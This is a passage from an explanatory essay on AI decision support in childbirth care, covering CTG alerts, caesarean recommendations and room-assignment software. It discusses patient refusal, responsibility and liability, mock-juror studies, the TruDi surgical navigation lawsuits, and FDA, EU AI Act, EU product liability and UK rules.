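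But a needless call does more harm when calls are frequent. In a hospital with 1,000 births a year, that network would raise about 144 alarms, about five of them correct. By the hundredth call, the obstetrician may have stopped hurrying. The hospital could have a second nurse review the trace first, in person or by video, as long as that takes only a minute or two.

If the software shows green but the nurse is worried, she should still call the obstetrician, and the green label shouldn't count against her. One midwife told Tome and colleagues that she would feel more confident about calling for help if she had written instructions to do so. Such backing would help junior staff, but it could easily become a requirement for calling. If the obstetrician's first question is what the software shows, a nurse who is worried despite a green label may not call next time.

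Under a simple policy that covers both versions, either the nurse or the software can call the obstetrician, and neither can cancel the other's call. While the obstetrician is on the way, the nurse can do things that are easy to undo, such as helping the woman onto her side and asking the theatre staff to get ready. The nurse should also say that she and the software disagree, since the woman may soon have to make a decision about it.

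### The software and the obstetrician agree, and the woman declines

Suppose the trace gets worse, and both the software and the obstetrician advise a caesarean. The woman had a hard recovery from her last one and says no.

She may reasonably ask how much the software adds to the obstetrician's opinion. Suppose each is right 80% of the time, and that in cases like hers a caesarean is the right advice half of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, then when both advise a caesarean there is a 94% chance that they are right:

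0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

If the software learned to copy obstetricians and makes the same mistakes as this obstetrician, their agreement leaves the chance at 80%. An obstetrician who tells her "the computer agrees with me" may be presenting one opinion as two, and a frightened woman can take it to mean that the discussion is over.

The obstetrician should explain what might happen to the woman and her baby if she waits, and how sure anyone can be. The obstetrician should also ask why she is refusing. If she is afraid of another haemorrhage, the team may be able to reduce the risk or at least prepare for it. If she doubts the reading of the trace, a second doctor can look at it. Many refusals are about timing. Doyley was willing to have a caesarean in an emergency, so she and her doctors could have agreed in advance on what would count as one, such as a drop in the baby's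 heart rate that lasts several minutes. The staff should ask for her consent again when it happens, if she can give it.

Refusing the advice isn't evidence that she lacks capacity, even when a machine agrees with it. In England, if she can understand the information, weigh it and communicate a decision, her refusal stands and the staff go on caring for her in labour. In Florida, the hospital might go to a judge, and a risk score could make that easier because a red label with a number beside it looks like neutral evidence. In a hearing like Doyley's, with no lawyer on her side, nobody might ask how often the label is wrong or point out that it measures only the danger to the baby.

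If doctors respect a woman's refusal, the obstetrician and the software will sometimes be right, and a baby will die or suffer brain damage that an operation would have prevented. Forcing women to have surgery also does harm, and not only to the women operated on. Predictions of disaster are sometimes wrong, so some women would have an operation they didn't need. Others might leave the hospital, as Pemberton did, and then no monitor or obstetrician could help them or their babies.

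## Who answers for harm after bad advice

Suppose the Boston robot suggests an ordinary labour room for a woman with a heart condition, and a busy resource nurse accepts the suggestion. The room has no cardiac monitor, so staff notice her abnormal heart rhythm too late to prevent lasting harm. "Who is responsible?" can mean four different things here.

| Kind of responsibility | What it means | Who has it in this invented case |
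| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal responsibility | Having contributed to the harm | The nurse, the software, and the developers who gave it no data on the monitor |
| Moral responsibility | Deserving blame | Anyone who should have known better and could have acted differently |
| Professional accountability | Having to explain a decision to an employer or a professional regulator | The nurse |
| Liability | Having a legal duty to compensate the patient | Usually the hospital, perhaps also the manufacturer |

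The nurse may have to explain her decision even if nobody blames her. An English hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, so it may have to pay even if its managers did nothing wrong. The software helped cause the harm, but it can't deserve blame, answer to a regulator or pay compensation.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. In outline:

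1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour well enough.
2. The manufacturer of a learning machine doesn't write the rules it follows, and those rules can change while it is in use.
3. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.

It follows that nobody is.

The second premise only partly fits the Boston software. Nobody wrote the rule that sent women with heart problems to the wrong room, but the researchers could test the software before anyone relied on it, and labour nurses spotted the problem in the simulation.

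The first premise is more doubtful. A dog owner who leaves the gate open is responsible if the dog bites a visitor, even though the owner couldn't predict which one. A hospital can't predict which woman will get a bad room, but it knows that untested software makes mistakes. So a common reply to Matthias is that people can assign duties in advance. The manufacturer has to test the software and disclose its limits, the hospital has to try the software on its own ward, and the nurse has to check certain facts before she accepts a suggestion. After an accident, investigators can ask who neglected a duty, even if nobody could have predicted the mistake.

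This reply addresses accountability and most questions of liability. It doesn't guarantee that somebody deserves blame, because a patient may be harmed even when everyone does their duty. But that also happens in medicine without machines, and a legal system can compensate the patient without blaming anyone.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has nearly the opposite worry. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that human operators can absorb blame in a similar way and so protect the technology:

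1. Many people and machines share control of an automated system.
2. The operator closest to an accident may have had very little of that control.
3. People tend to blame her anyway, because she is visible and formally in charge.
4. She therefore takes more of the blame than her control justifies, and the people who designed the system take less.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew, who suddenly had to fly by hand, lost control. Many accounts were more about the pilots' errors than about how automation had shaped their task.

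Assigning duties in advance can also go wrong in the way Elish describes. A hospital could make the resource nurse responsible for every assignment in its policy, then give her ten seconds to review each suggestion without listing the facts the software lacks. This would close Matthias's gap, but only by making the nurse a crumple zone. A duty is fair only if the person assigned it has the time, information and authority to carry it out.

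### Four outcomes in a negligence claim

In England, patients who sue for negligence must prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, a clinician is not in breach if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have accepted what she did. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that their opinion must stand up to logical analysis. American law varies between states, but claimants must prove much the same things.

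Suppose software recommends an immediate caesarean because of a worrying heart trace. This advice is right if waiting would injure the baby, and wrong if labour could safely continue.

| | The recommendation was right | The recommendation was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The obstetrician follows it | The baby is unharmed | The mother has an operation she didn't need |
| The obstetrician rejects it | The delay injures the baby | Labour continues safely |

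If the obstetrician follows correct advice, the decision injures nobody, so there is little to claim for. The mother could still sue if the obstetrician operated carelessly or didn't explain the alternatives.

If an obstetrician follows wrong advice to operate, the mother has to show that no responsible obstetrician would have operated on the information available. If the trace would have alarmed any competent reader, the obstetrician has a good defence, and the software hardly affects it. But if the monitor had picked up the mother's pulse instead of the baby's, and a minute's check would have revealed this, relying on the software's recommendation is a poor defence. Compensation would cover the operation and any complications.

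**She rejects right advice.** This can lead to the most expensive claims, because a baby with brain damage may need care for life. Rejecting the advice isn't in itself a breach, though. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge, in which leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. For the network trained on 35,000 births, about 1 alert in 29 would be correct. Looking at the trace takes a few minutes, so an obstetrician would struggle to justify ignoring an alert. But operating after every alert would mean about 28 needless caesareans for each baby in trouble, so an obstetrician who examined the trace, found it reassuring and wrote down why would have a much better defence, even if she turned out to be wrong.

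The parents would also have to prove causation, which English courts decide on the balance of probabilities. They can recover full compensation if the evidence suggests a 60% chance that a timely caesarean would have prevented the injury, but usually nothing if it suggests a 40% chance. The reviewers in the INFANT trial thought better care might have changed the outcome in 38% of the cases they examined. A court looks at the evidence about one baby, but this figure shows why a claim can fail even if staff plainly ignored a valid alert.

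**She rejects wrong advice.** Again, her decision injures nobody. But if the baby turns out to have been injured before labour, the parents' lawyers will probably ask about the red alert she dismissed.

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen argue that the law makes standard care the safest choice for doctors, whatever the software recommends. A doctor who follows unusual advice that turns out to be wrong may be liable, while one who rejects unusual advice that was right generally isn't. This encourages doctors to use software only to confirm what they had already decided, so much of its benefit is lost. The incentive could change if following the software became part of standard care.

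### What mock jurors decided

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested whether ordinary people judge doctors as the legal analysis suggests. They gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which software recommended standard or non-standard care, a doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. When the software recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted it less harshly than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, participants were no more lenient towards doctors who rejected it and gave standard care than towards doctors who accepted it. Following unusual advice therefore seems less risky for a doctor than the legal analysis suggests, at least in front of a jury.

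In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), 1,334 participants read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used software and whether the software had found the problem. They then asked participants whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

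| | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist worked without software | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Software also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Software found the problem and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Rejecting the software's correct advice increased the share who sided with the patient over the radiologist by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. When the software had made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share fell by only 6 points for the bleed and 2 for the cancer, and neither drop was statistically significant.

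Participants blamed the radiologist almost as much as if she had worked alone, which gives Elish's argument some support. But the researchers asked only about the radiologist, so the experiment can't show whether participants would also have blamed the manufacturer.

The results suggest that fear of being sued would encourage obstetricians to operate. An obstetrician who waits despite a red alert risks a lawsuit in which the alert is the main evidence against her, while a woman who had a needless caesarean may never find out. One partial remedy is to tell the jury how often the software is wrong. Bernstein and colleagues found that participants tended to be more lenient when they knew its error rates, so a hospital has a good reason to record the software's false alarms.

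Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another, and nobody in these experiments did either. In England, judges decide clinical negligence claims without a jury.

### The manufacturer's share and the hospital's

An American patient can sue a manufacturer for a defective design or for inadequate warnings. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, makers of medical products usually have to warn the doctor, not the patient. A clear warning that the software can mistake the mother's pulse for the baby's would therefore help the manufacturer and make it harder for an obstetrician to justify not checking.

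A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, but it can also be negligent itself, for example by buying software without trying it on its own patients, failing to install updates, or having too few midwives to respond to alerts. In the example of the woman with a heart condition, the hospital knew which room had the cardiac monitor, and the manufacturer could have found out only by asking. A reasonable division would make manufacturers answer for faults that would occur in any hospital, and hospitals for mistakes that depend on local rooms, patients and staffing.

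If a hospital and a manufacturer are both liable for the same injury in England, the patient can recover the full amount from either, and the two then divide the cost. If a court awards £10 million and finds the hospital 70% responsible and the manufacturer 30%, the hospital can pay the whole sum and reclaim £3 million from the manufacturer. A contract between them may change this split, but it doesn't reduce what the patient receives.

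### A surgical navigation system and two lawsuits

In 2026, Reuters investigated injuries in operations that used the TruDi Navigation System, in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi. According to an Acclarent post, the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

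In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the change, it received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. They describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025, including a leak of the fluid around the brain, a punctured skull base and two strokes. Most of these injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were.

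This striking increase doesn't show that the machine learning caused the additional reports, because Reuters gives no figure for how many operations used TruDi before and after the change. If surgeons used it ten times as often, ten times as many reports would be unsurprising. The FDA also warns that reports often lack detail, that several can describe the same incident, and that reports alone can't establish blame.

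Both patients who had strokes have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph, who had sinus surgery in June 2022, alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, who injured an artery that supplies the brain. Donna Fernihough makes a similar claim about an operation by the same surgeon in May 2023. Her lawsuit also alleges that the surgeon had warned Acclarent of unresolved problems, that Acclarent wanted AI as "a marketing tool", and that it aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters couldn't verify these claims. The surgeon had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent by 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. His lawyer said he couldn't comment because of patient privacy and the lawsuits.

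Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but didn't design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It says there is "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused any injury.

Reuters describes no court ruling or FDA conclusion that the AI caused an injury, and both lawsuits were pending when it published its investigation. To link a stroke to the AI, a patient would have to show that TruDi gave the wrong position, that the new software caused the error, and that the surgeon would have avoided the artery if TruDi had given the correct one. Without a recording of the screen, even the position error could be hard to prove.

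Reuters also found a report alleging that Sonio Detect, an AI system that helps analyse fetal ultrasound images, labels parts of the fetus wrongly. The report includes no mention of harm to a patient, and the system's owner, Samsung Medison, says it doesn't indicate a safety issue. An investigation can substantially change what such reports appear to show. Medtronic says it reviewed all 16 reported episodes involving its heart monitors and found that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, although this is the manufacturer's own assessment.

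### The rules in December 2026

The table applies the main rules to three kinds of system. The entries for the room-assignment robot are the least certain, because lawmakers wrote few of these rules with such a machine in mind.

| | Room-assignment robot | CTG alert | Caesarean recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it a medical device in the US? | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if it reads the heart trace or advises during labour |
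| When does the EU duty of human oversight start? | Probably never, or 2 December 2027 if it counts as managing workers | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Do the new EU product liability rules cover it? | Yes, if a company supplies it after 9 December 2026 | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Does strict product liability apply in Britain? | Unclear for software alone | Probably, if it comes inside a monitor | Unclear for software alone |

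#### The United States

A 2016 law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace the 2022 version. It issued a small correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't legally binding. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

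1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as test results and guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis of a recommendation for herself, so that she doesn't mainly rely on the software.

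A CTG alert fails the first criterion because it analyses a continuous signal. It would still be a device even if it came with a perfect explanation and left every decision to the midwife. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that uses a fetal heart monitor and measurements of contractions to determine when a woman at term should have a caesarean, and it fails all four criteria.

The FDA also doesn't consider the fourth criterion met when a decision is critical and time-sensitive, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis of the advice. It adds that automation bias gets worse in urgent situations. For example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from ordinary medical information can avoid regulation, but it counts as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

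A caesarean calculator used at an antenatal appointment might therefore escape regulation if it relied on the woman's records and showed how it reached its result. It would be legally safer if it presented both labour and a planned caesarean as options. The FDA says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, but for many women with a previous caesarean, both options are reasonable. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA updates two digital health final guidance documents* points out that the agency hasn't said single-recommendation software meets the third criterion, and that the agency may change its enforcement policy.

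The room-assignment robot gives no advice on diagnosis or treatment, and the 2016 law separately exempts hospital administrative software. But choosing where a patient goes can be a medical decision. The FDA classes software as a device if it uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre. A robot that told staff to move a woman to the operating room because her condition was worsening might be a device for the same reason.

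Software classed as a medical device may not have been tested on patients. Reuters reports that the FDA doesn't require such testing for most AI devices, since manufacturers can cite similar devices already on the market. About 15 of the 40 scientists in one of the agency's main AI units left or lost their jobs in 2025. A government spokesperson said the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product.

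#### The European Union's duty of human oversight

Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the EU AI Act of 2024 classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an independent assessment before sale. Software that issues CTG alerts or recommends caesareans would almost certainly need one, because European device rules are stricter for software whose mistakes could lead to surgery or serious harm.

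Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them (DATUREX, *Art. 14 AI Act*). For a CTG alert, this should at least mean showing the midwife the trace and the signal quality, and letting her dismiss the alert. Hospitals must choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that hospitals must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. That minimum may be too short for a birth injury, because parents often sue years later.

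These duties partly answer Elish's worry, because a hospital can't name a nurse as the overseer without giving her the power to overrule the software. However, the manufacturer and the hospital control different causes of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the law divides responsibility for it. The manufacturer has to make overseers aware of the bias, but a midwife who knows about it may still accept a bad suggestion because she is looking after too many women, which only the hospital can change.

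The AI Act's duties for AI in medical devices don't apply until 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by a year in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. The rules could change again before then. According to Taylor Wessing, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 that the device rules should become the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent.

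The Boston robot would probably not be high-risk as a medical device under the AI Act. The Act also classes systems as high-risk if they allocate work according to employees' behaviour or personal traits, but the Boston software used the number of patients each nurse had, which is neither. If a hospital added each nurse's speed or personality, the robot could fall under these employment rules, which apply from 2 December 2027 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Human-oversight duties would then apply because of the robot's effect on nurses rather than patients.

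#### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the previous rules. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for injuries caused by a defect even if they weren't careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Member states have to put the directive into national law.

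The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it. In a case like the TruDi lawsuits, this could help a patient who can show that the displayed position was probably wrong but cannot show which part of the software failed.

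A wrong output isn't always a defect, because nobody can build a CTG alert that is always right, and even one with many false alarms might be worth having. But if an alert regularly reports the mother's pulse as the baby's when competing products don't, a patient could reasonably argue that it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If her claim concerns a caesarean recommendation, she might show that the manufacturer trained the software to predict obstetricians' decisions but sold it as advice on what they should decide.

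A hospital may want to retrain the room-assignment robot on its own nurses. Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it into use can take on the manufacturer's liability, so a hospital that retrained the robot might become responsible for a defect that the original manufacturer didn't create.

The directive doesn't make obstetricians or midwives liable without fault. National negligence law still applies to them. For nearly 20 months, patients in the EU will be able to sue under the new product rules while the AI Act's duties for medical devices are still on hold.

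#### The United Kingdom

British patients can sue a hospital for negligence whichever kind of system gave the advice. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for products, but it covers "goods" and doesn't mention software. A CTG monitor with built-in alerts is clearly a product, but it is uncertain whether a downloaded program that assigns rooms or recommends caesareans is one. In 2025, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, took on a review of product liability that includes digital products and AI.

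The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, has also set up a national commission on AI in healthcare. Its call for evidence covered how to divide responsibility between regulators, companies, healthcare organisations and individuals. The MHRA has also proposed putting much medical software in stricter classes, so fewer manufacturers could certify their own products. This would affect CTG alerts and caesarean recommendations more than the robot, which probably isn't a medical device in Britain either. These are still plans and reviews, so for now British hospitals have no direct equivalent of the AI Act's duty to give overseers training and authority.

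### What the label "advisory only" can shift

Manufacturers often describe their software as advisory and state that the clinician makes the final decision. This label helps define the product's purpose, which influences how regulators classify it. It can also support the manufacturer's argument that a doctor who followed the advice blindly was misusing the product, and manufacturers can use it in contracts to move some of the cost of harm to the hospital.

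A label can't exempt a CTG alert from regulation in the US, because the alert analyses a signal. In the EU, a manufacturer can't use a disclaimer to exclude its liability to an injured patient under the new directive, and a warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe. Even a dashboard that recommends nothing, like the one in the ORACLE-AI trial, could mislead staff if its numbers were wrong.

The label also assumes that someone has time to check the advice. In the INFANT trial, the median was nine alerts per labour. Suppose one obstetrician covers 12 women in labour for eight hours, and the alerts are spread evenly:

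12 women × 9 alerts / 8 hours = 13.5 alerts an hour

If an obstetrician spends three minutes on each alert, she needs about 40 minutes of every hour to check them. Midwives can deal with most of them, but they have other work too. If the hospital allows only 20 seconds per alert when it plans staffing, nobody is properly checking them, whatever the label says. A court could still find the obstetrician negligent for missing something obvious, but the hospital should answer for a workload that made careful checks impossible. The manufacturer should share the responsibility if it could have foreseen how busy users would be.

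Regulating advisory software as a device doesn't give the obstetrician more time to check its advice either. The FDA's rule on urgent decisions puts the software under the agency's oversight but doesn't ensure that anyone checks each recommendation. Before a hospital makes clinicians responsible for the software, it should time them using it on a busy shift. If they can't check the advice in the time they have, the hospital needs more staff or fewer alerts, or it should stop using the software.
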